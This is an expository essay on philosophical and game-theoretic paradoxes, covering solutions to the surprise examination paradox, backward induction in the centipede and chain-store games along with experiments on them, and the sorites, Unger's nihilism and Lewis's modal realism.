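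Quine's diagnosis is simple, but it implies that the students learn nothing from their teacher, which is hard to believe. They seem to know which topics she will cover and how she will grade their work, because she has told them. They don't know these things if nobody can know anything about the future, but a puzzle about exams seems too little reason to adopt such a general scepticism. Quine later proposed giving up the notion of knowledge and speaking only of true beliefs that people hold more or less firmly. This would not remove the puzzle, because we can also state it using what the students may rationally believe.

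### Announcements that refer to themselves

Other authors asked what the students can prove instead of what they know, and then had to decide which premises the students may use. Suppose an exam is a surprise if nobody can deduce its date in advance from the fact alone that there will be an exam that week. Then the students can rule out Friday but no other day. On Wednesday evening, that fact leaves both Thursday and Friday open, so an exam on Thursday would be a surprise. To rule out Thursday, the students must also use the teacher's promise of a surprise. So for their argument to work, the announcement has to say that nobody can deduce the date from the announcement itself.

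In 1964 Frederic Fitch showed how to write such an announcement in the language of arithmetic, using Gödel's technique for constructing a sentence about its own provability. Chow gives Fitch's proof for a two-day week. Let A be the announcement "Either the exam is on Monday and nobody can prove this from A, or it is on Tuesday and nobody can prove this from A and the fact that there was no exam on Monday".

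1. If A is true and there is no exam on Monday, the exam is on Tuesday. This follows from what A says.
2. So somebody can prove from A, and the fact that there was no exam on Monday, that the exam is on Tuesday. The second half of A is therefore false.
3. So if A is true, its first half is true and the exam is on Monday.
4. Line 3 is itself a proof from A that the exam is on Monday, so the first half of A is false too.
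5. Therefore, A is false.

The proof is correct, but critics objected that it puts the fault with the teacher, who kept her word, instead of with the students. Chow answers that the teacher's announcement did not mean A, and that the students' mistake was to read it as A, which their argument required. The announcement that came true on Wednesday meant something more ordinary, such as that the exam would psychologically surprise them, and they cannot use this to rule out every day.

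David Kaplan and Richard Montague also used self-reference in 1960, but they kept the word "know". They added "or this announcement is known to be false" to the announcement. They then reduced the number of days to zero, which leaves only the sentence "This sentence is known to be false". If the sentence is true, it is known to be false, and so it is false. This proves that it is false, and anyone who follows the proof knows this. The sentence is therefore known to be false, which makes it true.

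Kaplan and Montague's paradox is a serious problem for theories of knowledge, but it is closer to the liar paradox than to the original classroom puzzle. Several commentators complained that versions like this address a different problem. Chow came to agree about Kaplan and Montague's, and removed papers that dealt only with it from his bibliography of the surprise examination.

### Truths that one person cannot know

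Suppose the week has only one day. The teacher is then telling her students, "You have an exam tomorrow and you don't know it". This may well be true, and her colleagues can know it. But the students can't, because if they knew there would be an exam, the second half would be false. Roy Sorensen calls such a truth a blindspot for the people who cannot know it.

In *Blindspots* (1988), he used the idea to explain the longer puzzle. If the students have had no exam by Thursday evening, the announcement implies "The exam is on Friday and you do not know it". They cannot know that, so they no longer know the announcement is true, although they have forgotten nothing and the teacher is as reliable as before. An exam on Friday would therefore surprise them, and line 1 is wrong.

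Sorensen agrees with Quine about Thursday evening but not about the start of the week. At that point the teacher has told the students only that one of five things is true, namely that the exam is on Monday and they will not know this beforehand, or that it is on Tuesday and they will not know this beforehand, and so on through Friday. People can often know that one of several blindspots is true without knowing which. For example, an author can reasonably believe that her book contains a mistake, though she cannot reasonably believe this of any particular sentence she asserts in it. So the students can learn something from the announcement and still lose that knowledge by Thursday evening if the exam is on Friday.

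Robert Binkley argued in 1968 that the students should disbelieve the announcement from the beginning, because they can foresee that they will disbelieve it on Thursday. Sorensen replied that they can foresee only that they will disbelieve it if there has been no exam by then, so they have no reason to adopt an opinion now that they may never have grounds to hold.

Sorensen also wrote the encyclopedia's article, which presents his solution last and at greatest length, so its survey is not neutral. But others have defended similar views. Levy's *The Solution to the Surprise Exam Paradox* (2009) combines the blindspot argument with two others from the literature to show that an exam on the last day can be a surprise.

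Chow presents one of Sorensen's formalizations, for two days, as a clash between four assumptions:

- The students know all the truths of logic, including the rules about knowledge used in the argument.
- They know whatever follows from things they know.
- Nobody knows anything false.
- On the first evening, they know that on the second evening they will know that the announcement is true.

These cannot all be true, so a person's doubts about them must add up to at least 1. Authors disagree widely about which to doubt. Quine denied the fourth. Immerman, in *Question closure to solve the surprise test*, rejects the principle behind the second, that someone who competently deduces a conclusion from something she knows thereby knows the conclusion. Others have suggested that the students cannot be sure of remembering the announcement all week, or that people can know something without knowing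 that they know it.

Sorensen invented a version without a week to test these last suggestions. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line, each able to see only the backs of those who come before him in the alphabet. The teacher shows them one gold star and four silver ones and secretly puts a star on each back. She announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam, and that he will not know he has it until they break the line. The students argue that Eric cannot have the gold star, because he would see four silver ones and know. Since Eric is ruled out, Don would know if he saw three silver ones, and so on down to Art. The students can go through this argument on the spot, so it does not depend on their memory over several days. Chow thinks this suggests that anyone who blames memory has missed the point.

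### Kritchman and Raz on consistency

*The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) again defines knowing the date in terms of proof, but adds a condition. The self-referring announcement A contradicts itself, so anything can be proved from it. On Sunday evening the students can prove from A that the exam is on Monday, and also that it is on Tuesday, but nobody would say that they know either. Kritchman and Raz therefore require that the students can prove that the exam is on a particular day and cannot prove that it is on any other. Let B be the announcement with "know" in this sense. Kritchman and Raz discuss a five-day week, but two days are enough to show where the students get stuck.

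1. Suppose there is no exam on Monday. On Monday evening, the students can prove from B that it is on Tuesday.
2. B therefore rules out an exam on Tuesday unless they can also prove that it is on Monday. They can do that only if B, combined with ordinary mathematics, is inconsistent.
3. So B does not imply that the exam is not on Tuesday. It implies only that if B and ordinary mathematics are consistent, the exam is not on Tuesday.
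4. To rule out Monday, the students would have to be able to prove on Sunday evening that the exam is on Monday. For that, they would first have to prove that B and ordinary mathematics are consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the students cannot rule out Monday.

On this account, the hidden mistake is in the step from ruling out the last day to ruling out the day before it. Students who believe that the system is consistent can rule out the last day, but no other. Sorensen and Levy, by contrast, think that the students cannot rule out the last day.

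Kritchman and Raz had good evidence that the consistency premise matters, because with that premise the same kind of elimination gave them a new proof of Gödel's theorem. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin had proved that for any consistent system there is a length L such that the system cannot prove that any particular number has a complexity greater than L. Yet there are too few short programs to output all the numbers from 0 to 2^(L+1), so at least one of those numbers has a complexity greater than L. If there were exactly one, the system could prove which one it was by running short programs that output all the others. By Chaitin's theorem a consistent system can't do this, so if the system is consistent, there are at least two. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could prove that there are at least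 two, then at least three, and so on, until it had proved that there are more such numbers than the range contains. So no consistent system can prove its own consistency.

*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives a version of this proof without the counting and compares it to the paradox of the heap. Each step looks harmless, and the contradiction comes only from repeating the step.

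The argument is less convincing as a diagnosis of the classroom puzzle. Nobody can prove B consistent from within the system, but a student may believe it is. If she also believes B, she can infer on Sunday evening that the exam will be on Monday. She does not know this in Kritchman and Raz's sense, but she will revise that night, and the exam will not surprise her. In a five-day week she could make the same inference about Thursday if there had been no exam by Wednesday evening. The students' original argument was about what they would expect, and it seems to apply again once they can use beliefs they cannot prove.

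### Why the papers disagree

Chow explained the disagreement by noting that resolving a paradox takes two steps, stating exactly what the argument is and then finding the fault in it. "Surprise" is vague in the original story, so authors can reasonably make it precise in different ways, and whether a version captures the essence of the story is partly a matter of opinion. Fitch found a self-contradictory announcement and Sorensen found incompatible assumptions about knowledge, but in different arguments. Chow concluded that most authors had resolved the paradox and that most of their controversies were false ones.

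Chow also thought that someone who finds a set of assumptions that cannot all be true need not decide which of them to reject. Finding the inconsistency is enough to show the students that they should not trust their argument, but it does not identify which assumption is false. Lycan defines a paradox as an inconsistent set of very plausible propositions, so Chow's method may explain what happened in the classroom and still leave a paradox about knowledge.

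Later authors have continued to offer solutions. Nowik's *Resolution of the Surprise Exam Paradox* (2014) argues that the story uses two notions of surprise. The students assume that an exam is no surprise if they can prove that morning that it must be that day, even if they can also prove that it cannot be that day, and even if the same kind of proof failed on Monday and Tuesday. By this odd standard, the exam on Wednesday did not surprise them. *A solution to the surprise exam paradox* (2017) argues instead that the students overlook that the teacher might give the exam on a day when she wrongly believes it will be a surprise.

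Logicians have since modeled the puzzle with newer tools. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) cites a 2022 solution by Aldini, Alexander and Graziani, and *Muddy Waters* (2025) cites further formal studies from 2022 and 2025. None of this work has produced a consensus.

If Nowik or Fitch is right, the students' conclusion is true in the sense their argument needs, because no exam can be a surprise by Nowik's odd standard and no exam can make A true. People who reject line 4 have the ordinary sense of "surprise" in mind, and in that sense Wednesday's exam refutes the line whichever diagnosis is correct. Not every conclusion reached by working backwards from a last stage can be refuted this way. Sorensen has argued that the students' reasoning is the same as a proof that rational players never cooperate in a game with a known last round, but Chow disagrees because the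 conclusion about the game is counterintuitive but doesn't contradict anything.

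## Backward induction in games (1957 to 2026)

Game theorists study how people should choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose. To work out how rational players would play a game, they often start with the last move and reason back to the first, as the students in the surprise examination reasoned back from Friday. This method, called backward induction, works well in many games. But in games where both players could gain by cooperating for a while, it leads to advice that hardly anyone would follow. Even some theorists who think the reasoning is valid would not follow it.

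### The centipede game

*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced what became known as the centipede game. Suppose Ruth and Sam take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. If a player stops, both collect the amounts in the table. If a player passes, the other moves. The amounts follow the pattern of a longer game that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) gave to chess players in *Checkmate*.

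| Move | Who chooses | Ruth gets if the game stops here | Sam gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Sam | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Ruth | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Sam | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody stops | – | $64 | $16 |

Suppose also that each player cares only about their own winnings.

1. At move 4, Sam gets $32 if he stops and $16 if he passes. So he would stop.
2. At move 3, Ruth gets $16 if she stops. If she passes, Sam will stop and she will get $8. So she would stop.
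3. At move 2, Sam gets $8 if he stops. If he passes, Ruth will stop and he will get $4. So he would stop.
4. At move 1, Ruth gets $4 if she stops. If she passes, Sam will stop and she will get $2.
5. Therefore, Ruth should stop at once.

Ruth then leaves with $4 and Sam with $1. If neither had stopped, each would have got sixteen times as much. Even if Sam had stopped at move 4, both would have done better. The loss can be far greater in a longer game. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) describes a 100-move version in which the first player stops at once and each player gets 2, although each would get 202 if nobody stopped.

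The argument depends on what the players know about each other, as well as on their wanting money. Line 1 requires only that Sam is rational, meaning that he chooses whatever he expects to pay him most. Line 2 requires Ruth to know that he is rational. Line 3 requires Sam to know that she knows it, and line 4 adds another layer of knowledge. Game theorists usually cover all the layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on.

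Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar argument in 1957 about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play 100 rounds and know it, both will defect in round 100, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Fear of retaliation might make them cooperate in earlier rounds, but nothing they do in round 99 can change what happens in round 100, so both will defect in round 99 too, and so on back to round 1. They end up with 100 each instead of the 300 each they would get by cooperating in every round.

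### Selten and the chain store

The German economist Reinhard Selten had more reason than most to trust backward induction. In 1965 he introduced subgame perfection, a standard for rational play that rules out threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. He later shared a Nobel Prize with John Nash and John Harsanyi for such work, according to Econlib. Yet in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1978, Selten described a game in which he would not follow the induction himself.

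A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter the market, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or fight by cutting its prices.

| What happens in a town | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
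| The competitor enters and the store gives way | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

If the last competitor enters, the store has no one left to deter, so it gives way and earns 2 instead of 0. Knowing this, the last competitor enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the store gives way in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 40.

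The store could instead try to deter its competitors. Fighting one costs it 2, but deterring a later one earns it an extra 3. Suppose it plans to fight in the first 17 towns and give way in the last three. If nobody enters the first 17, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If the first ten competitors enter and the next seven stay out after watching those fights, it still earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41. A competitor has good reason to take the threat seriously, because he earns less by entering than by staying out if the chance of a fight is above one half.

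In a passage that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, Selten wrote that he would follow the deterrence theory if he had to play as the store, and that most people seemed inclined to do the same. In his experience, mathematically trained people recognize that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

Selten considered two explanations. The first was that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may get some satisfaction from how the game goes as well as from the payoffs. If someone dislikes betraying a partner who has trusted him, for example, the numbers in the game do not describe what he wants. Selten found this explanation less satisfactory for the chain store. That seems right, since a store that fights to scare off competitors may care only about profit.

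Selten's preferred explanation was that human rationality is limited. He proposed that people make decisions at three levels: by following routines, by imagining how events might unfold, and by reasoning from explicit assumptions. A person can then understand the induction at one level but act on a decision reached at another. This may explain why people ignore the induction, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The calculation about deterrence gives a better reason to ignore it, provided that real competitors would be frightened. Selten could therefore accept that the argument is valid and still refuse to act on it, because its premises could be false of the people he would be playing against.

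### How a small doubt changes the result

Rosenthal thought the problem was treating other people's moves as certain. He asked people to imagine choosing between a fixed sum and letting a stranger decide what they got. The stranger could choose either a million dollars for them and one dollar for himself, or nothing for both. Even when told that the stranger was very sensible, people would always settle for some sum below a million dollars rather than rely on him. Rosenthal concluded that players should assign a probability to each later move and reason backwards using those probabilities.

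The effect on the centipede game is large. At move 3, Ruth gets $16 by stopping. If she passes, she can expect 8 + 56p dollars, where p is the chance that Sam also passes. This is more than $16 if p is above 1/7. With these payoffs, the threshold at moves 1 and 2 is also 1/7. So a player who cares only about money should pass whenever she thinks the chance that the other player will pass next is above 1/7.

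Small doubts can also grow as one works backwards. In one of Rosenthal's examples, the player at the last move passes only 10% of the time. This reduces the expected loss from passing at the move before, so the other player passes there 22% of the time. The probability keeps rising and reaches 100% before the theorist gets back to the first move, so Rosenthal's players start by cooperating even though they reason backwards.

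In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, placed the doubt in the competitors' beliefs about the store. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) explains that competitors in these models think there is a small chance that the store is of a different type, which either profits from fighting even in the short run or is unable to do anything else. An ordinary store can then fight so that competitors mistake it for this aggressive type.

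With Selten's payoffs, one can work out how small the doubt may be. Let p be the probability that the store is aggressive.

1. In the last town, only an aggressive store fights. The competitor there stays out if p is above 1/2.
2. Suppose that p is below 1/2 in the second-last town. If ordinary stores always fought there, a fight would reveal nothing. The last competitor would enter anyway, and an ordinary store would have fought for no benefit.
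3. If ordinary stores never fought there, a fight would convince the last competitor that the store was aggressive. He would stay out, so it would pay an ordinary store to fight.
4. In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that after a fight the last competitor thinks the two types equally likely. The total chance of a fight is then 2p.
5. The second-last competitor stays out if 2p is above 1/2, which means that p is above 1/4.

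The threshold halves again with each earlier town, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. With seven towns left it is 1/128, or about 0.8%. So if the competitors initially see a 1% chance that the store is aggressive, the first 14 stay out.

In the same year, all four economists jointly published a similar result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player thinks the other might be committed to "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. However small that chance is, the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that does not grow with the length of the game. Two selfish players therefore cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game.

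Selten's argument is valid, but it assumes that the competitors have no doubt about the store. If they are only 99% sure, that premise is false, which is how a doubt of 1% can overturn the conclusion.

Trockel thought these models removed the difficulty for anyone studying real markets, where people are rarely certain about each other. He was less satisfied with them as an answer to Selten, who had ruled out such uncertainty. His own answer was to let the store choose its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. He argued that this makes no difference to the decision, because the response matters only if the competitor does enter. A competitor can then expect a fight without doubting that the store is rational. If the store fights seven competitors and this keeps out the next nine, it has already earned 45, more than the 40 it would earn by always giving way. But a defender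 of the induction can object to the change of order, because the induction depends on what the store would do when it already knows that a competitor has entered.

### What a surprising move does to the argument

Another group of critics accepted that the players begin with no doubts but asked whether they could remain without doubts as the game went on. Line 3 of the centipede argument concerns what Sam would do at move 2. He gets to choose there only if Ruth has passed at move 1, which a rational Ruth would never do if the argument is right. So Sam would have just seen her do something he had been certain she would not do.

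He might conclude that she is careless or generous, or that she has doubts about him. In any of these cases, he can no longer be sure that she will stop at move 3. If he thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one in seven, he should pass too. Ruth can work this out before she moves, and it gives her a reason to pass at move 1, so passing may be rational after all.

Rosenthal had already asked whether a player should ignore such evidence. Ken Binmore, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, and Philip Reny developed the objection in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In Reny's version, as Levitt and colleagues summarize it, the players may share a belief in each other's rationality at the start, but they cannot still share it once the first player has passed. Pettit and Sugden argued that the players cannot carry out the induction, because it requires their shared belief to survive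 whatever they do.

This is a full diagnosis because it identifies a hidden premise and can explain why the argument looked right. The premise is that the players would keep trusting each other's rationality after any move. Someone who works backwards decides what happens at the later moves before asking how the players could have reached them, so she has no reason to consider what they would think along the way.

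Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American game theorist, defended the induction. In 1995 he proved that if the players have common knowledge of rationality, the first player stops at once. In his proof, a rational player is one who would choose sensibly at every point where she might have to move, including points that rational players never reach. So if Ruth is rational, she would stop at move 3 even if she had passed at move 1. Sam never has to revise his opinion of her, because she stops at move 1.

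Aumann's theorem and the objection are compatible. Aumann assumed that Ruth would be rational at move 3 whatever she had done before, while his critics pointed out that Sam would have good reason to doubt this if he saw her pass. Anyone who finds the induction unconvincing can accept the theorem and reject the idea that two sensible people could be in the position it describes. Kaneko and Ishikawa credit Aumann with showing that the induction is logically valid, but not with resolving the paradox.

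Some people accept the conclusion. In *Opinion 70*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls the induction a veridical paradox in Quine's sense, meaning that its conclusion is strange but true, though he thinks game theorists should call their assumption "greedy paranoia" instead of rationality. Aumann himself wrote in 1992, in a remark that Levitt and colleagues quote, that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it".

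### Experiments with students and chess players

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had pairs of people play for real money. The players took turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pile. Taking it ended the game and left the smaller share to the other player. Every standard theory predicted that the first player would take the larger share immediately, but according to Levitt and colleagues, only about 5% did. McKelvey and Palfrey deliberately chose a game in which they expected the theory to predict badly. They suggested that players might continue because they see a small chance that the other player is an altruist. This explanation is much like the economists' models of 1982.

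*On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study with anonymous players who faced different opponents over ten rounds. Players shifted towards stopping on the first move somewhat faster than in the original.

Perhaps most people pass because they don't think far enough ahead. Chess players are used to thinking ahead, and in *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked players stopped at the first move when they knew they were facing another chess player. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately. In a laboratory, students also stopped early far more often against chess players than against other students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the players' rationality and their opinion of their opponents' rationality mattered more than kindness.

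Levitt and colleagues tried to repeat the field experiment at two American chess tournaments in 2008, with 206 players. Their centipede game had six moves and began with the amounts in the table above. If nobody stopped, the first player got $256 and the second $64. The players sat in separate rooms and sent their moves by computer. The first player stopped at once in only 3.9% of the games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so.

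To check whether these players could reason backwards, Levitt and colleagues also had them play race to 100. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because her opponent must then leave a total from 91 to 99. To be sure of reaching 90, she must first reach 80, and so on back to 10, which the second player can always reach on his first turn. In 57% of the games, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes after that. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals were the less obvious 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of the games were solved on the first move.

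Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Two of these players reached the last move, and both passed, which left each with $64 instead of $128. Overall, 37% of players who reached the last move passed. That choice requires no backward reasoning, so those who passed there probably cared about something besides their own winnings, such as rewarding a partner who had kept the game going.

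It is still unclear why the two chess studies disagree so sharply. Levitt and colleagues had the same pairs play all three games, which might have encouraged cooperation, but players who began with the centipede game stopped at once even less often. They also did not tell players that their opponents played chess, although most players probably assumed so at a tournament. Under the 1/7 rule, two groups of equally good players could behave very differently, because the move that pays best is the one that members of the group expect from each other.

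Later work has mostly agreed with the earlier findings. Kaneko and Ishikawa, citing an exhaustive survey by García-Pola and colleagues, report that experiments have shown large departures from backward induction. They theorize that people cannot compare distant payoffs precisely, and that inertia keeps them passing until the end is near. This may well describe the 100-move games that interest them. It is less plausible for the chess players, who had only six moves and could easily see that the amounts kept doubling.

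### What behaviour can show about ideal players

Diogenes refuted the claim that nothing moves by crossing the room, because the claim applied to him too. Ruth's argument is about players who care only about money and have common knowledge of rationality, so if she passes, a defender of the induction can reply that she or Sam did not meet those conditions. The Grandmasters who stopped at once don't prove the defender right either, since they may have expected their opponents to stop without being certain of anything.

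In the experiments, line 1 was false of the players who passed at the last move, and knowing that many people do this may change the best choice even for a perfectly selfish player. First players who passed at move 1 in the tournament games earned an average of $44.85, instead of the $4 they would have got by stopping. Someone who knew those figures and cared only about money should have passed. So if line 5 is advice for Ruth about playing with these people, it is false, and she can know this without deciding whether Aumann or his critics are right.

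Selten was rejecting advice of this kind. He expected real competitors to fear a store that fought, and he could have tested that by watching some. The same confidence about ideally rational players is much harder to justify, because no one has ever observed one. The feeling that two of them would surely cooperate may come from imagining ordinary people who are unusually good at calculation.

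## Accepting the conclusion: the modern sorites, modal realism and the incredulous stare (1973 to 2026)

Zeilberger responded to backward induction by accepting its strange conclusion. Two American philosophers accepted conclusions that are much harder to believe. In 1979, Peter Unger used a version of the heap to argue that there are no stones, tables or people. David Lewis argued from 1973 until his death in 2001 that every way the world could have been is a universe as real as ours. It is easier to see why anyone would accept Unger's argument after looking at what people have to believe if they reject it.

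### The heap with a single premise

The ancient questioner led the answerer through thousands of separate steps. Modern philosophers usually put them all into one general premise:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. For every number n, if n grains do not make a heap, n + 1 grains do not make a heap.
3. Therefore, 10,000 grains do not make a heap.

Applying line 2 to each number from 1 to 9,999 in turn leads from line 1 to line 3. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) remarks that such paradoxes look like verbal tricks at first but have turned out to be deeper and harder the more rigorously philosophers have studied them.

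In this version, a person who is certain that line 1 is true and line 3 is false can no longer spread her doubt over thousands of steps. If she accepts the logic, she must be certain that line 2 is false. But in ordinary logic, if line 2 is false, there is a number n such that n grains do not make a heap and n + 1 grains do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no inquiry could establish the smallest number of grains needed for a heap, and most people doubt that there is one. A diagnosis has to deal with this boundary and explain why line 2 looked right.

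Supervaluationists point out that nobody has decided exactly what "heap" means. Suppose that speakers could draw the line anywhere from 50 to 150 grains without misusing the word. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true wherever they draw the line, false if it is false wherever they draw it, and otherwise neither. "100 grains make a heap" is neither. Line 2 is false, because wherever the line goes, some number of grains is the first to make a heap. But no particular number is a counterexample to line 2, since none is the boundary on every way of drawing the line, and that may be why line 2 looked right. Anyone who accepts the theory has to believe that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, although this isn't true of any particular number.

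Other philosophers give every statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1. Suppose that "n grains make a heap" has degree 0 for one grain, rises by the same amount with each extra grain, and reaches 1 at 10,000. By Łukasiewicz's rule for "if … then", each application of line 2 has degree 1 − 1/9,999, or about 0.9999. Line 2 looked right because it is almost perfectly true, and the argument fails because the small losses of truth add up over 9,999 steps. This explanation is attractive but has odd consequences. If "This is a heap" is half true, so is "This is not a heap", and on the usual rule for "and", so is "This is a heap and it is not a heap". The theory also implies that "500 grains make a heap" has an exact degree of truth.

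Williamson keeps ordinary logic and accepts the boundary. Perhaps 87 grains do not make a heap and 88 do. On his view, the meaning of "heap" depends on how many people use the word, and slightly different habits would have moved the boundary to 86 or 89. Someone who guessed the right number would be right only by luck, so nobody can know where the boundary is. We find line 2 plausible because we can never recognise the number that makes it false. This position is called epistemicism, and its drawback is that it requires believing that people's loose use of a word somehow fixes an exact number.

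Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, tries to reduce that difficulty. He thinks that every statement about heaps is true or false, but that the heaps are scattered irregularly through the unclear range because people use the word irregularly there. For example, 71 grains might make a heap, 72 might not, and 73 might again. This avoids a single boundary, but it means that adding a grain can turn a heap into something that is not a heap, which seems at least as strange. Watson is more convincing about why line 2 looked right. He thinks we believe only that one more grain generally makes no difference, which allows exceptions, as does our belief that dogs bark. He also cites a 2025 argument by Bobzien that people wrongly infer that one more grain never makes a difference from the principle that it never clearly makes one.

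### Unger on stones and people

Unger (1979), in *There are no ordinary things*, avoided all these costs by accepting the conclusion. His main argument concerns three claims:

1. There is at least one stone.
2. Every stone consists of many atoms, though not infinitely many.
3. If you take one atom away from a stone as gently as possible, a stone remains.

By the third claim, you can keep removing atoms and still have a stone when none are left, which contradicts the second. Most people give up the third claim, but Unger gave up the first. The same reasoning applies to tables and people, so he concluded that they do not exist either.

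Unger can also accept every line of the argument about wheat. If there are no heaps, 10,000 grains do not make one, and line 2 has no exceptions. He needs no truth gaps, degrees of truth or hidden boundary.

But line 2 also works downwards, as the ancient questioners knew. It implies that removing a grain never destroys a heap, so if any number of grains makes a heap, a single grain does too. Anyone who keeps line 2 must therefore either deny that there are heaps, as Unger did, or call a single grain a heap. Unger could point out that zero atoms can't make a stone, but most people are just as sure that the thing in their hand is a stone.

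Unger can agree that there is matter in your hand and deny only that it is a stone, so holding up a stone would not refute him the way Diogenes' walk refuted the claim that nothing moves. A critic may reply that people learn the word "stone" from things like this one, so if the word means anything, it applies to them. In *Why There Are No People*, Unger answers by asking readers to imagine an object with a slightly unusual shape, and to call it and anything similar enough in shape a "nacknick". The word is easy to use but leads to the same kind of paradox, so he concludes that nothing is a nacknick and that ordinary words such as "stone" apply to nothing either. The example makes it plausible that people can use a word whose rules conflict, but it does not show that such a word applies to nothing, since people might keep it for the clear cases and ignore the rule that causes the paradox.

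Grim, in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, lists swizzle sticks and Peter Unger among the things that would not exist if Unger's arguments were sound, and warns that accepting such arguments has hidden consequences. He disputes that those who accept these conclusions about ordinary objects can easily protect everything else from sorites arguments, as they have supposed. Unger's second claim itself contains the word "many", which the Stoics' opponents used in their own sorites arguments. Unger eventually gave up the view, and in 1990 he published a book about what it takes for a person to survive.

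### Schiffer and the survey of philosophers

Stephen Schiffer, another American philosopher, thought that the sorites has no "happy-face" solution, his term in *The Things We Mean* (2003) for one that identifies the false claim and explains its appeal so well that the claim no longer tempts anyone. De Morgan's proof that 2 = 1 has one, because nobody who has understood the division by zero is tempted again. Schiffer thought that the sorites has only an "unhappy-face" solution, which explains why there is no happy-face one. In his view, the fault lies in the concept itself, which inclines us towards incompatible judgements and contains nothing that settles the conflict.

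If Schiffer is right, anyone who suspends judgement about line 3 until she has a fully satisfying diagnosis will do so for ever. But it is hard to show that no such diagnosis exists. Before Cauchy, someone could have argued that the concept of motion was faulty and that Zeno's arguments would never have a satisfying answer.

Philosophers have not agreed on what the flaw in the sorites argument is. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. One question was whether vagueness is semantic (a matter of language), epistemic (a matter of ignorance) or metaphysical (a matter of how things are in themselves). According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,431 people answered this question, and they could choose more than one answer.

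| View of vagueness | Accept or lean towards it | Choose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Epistemic | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Metaphysical | 20.8% | 15.2% |

The survey question closest to whether 10,000 grains make a heap was about when several things make up a larger thing. Of the 574 people who answered it, 8.2% favoured the view that several things never make up a larger one. On that view there are no stones or heaps, though its defenders have arguments besides Unger's.

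### Lewis's worlds and what they cost

Lewis called his view modal realism. He held that other worlds differ from ours "not in kind but only in what goes on at them" (quoted in deRosset 2023). On this view, each world has its own space and time, and nothing in one can affect anything in another. Some worlds contain talking donkeys. For Lewis, we call our world "actual" only because we are in it, much as we call the place where we are "here".

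In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis began with something everyone believes, that there are many ways things could have been, and said that these ways are what he meant by possible worlds. *David Lewis on Ways Things Might Be* (Fisher 2024) traces what became of this argument. Robert Stalnaker objected in 1976 that a way things could have been is more like a property than a universe. Similarly, you can believe that there are many ways to arrange your furniture without believing in many furnished rooms.

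By 1986 Lewis was relying on the theory's usefulness. With enough worlds, he could define what is possible as what is true in at least one world, and what is necessary as what is true in all of them. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which I strike it. He also used worlds to explain properties and the content of beliefs. Bricker (2014) quotes his claim that the hypothesis is "serviceable", and that this is a reason to think it true. Oberlin College's *Modal Realism* describes his comparison with mathematics, where people accept a vast number of sets because the resulting theory is so useful. Bricker points out that the argument assumes a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true, which is controversial.

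Many people who heard the theory could not believe it but had no argument against it. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes the "incredulous stare" Lewis sometimes received as a look of disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, and recalls him saying that he did not know how to refute one. Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, devoted a section to the stare. He admitted that modal realism conflicts sharply with common opinion about what exists, and he counted this as a serious disadvantage. He respected common sense because he thought people with limited abilities are wise to change their existing opinions as little as they can, not because he thought it has any special insight. The firmer an opinion is, the greater the disadvantage of denying it.

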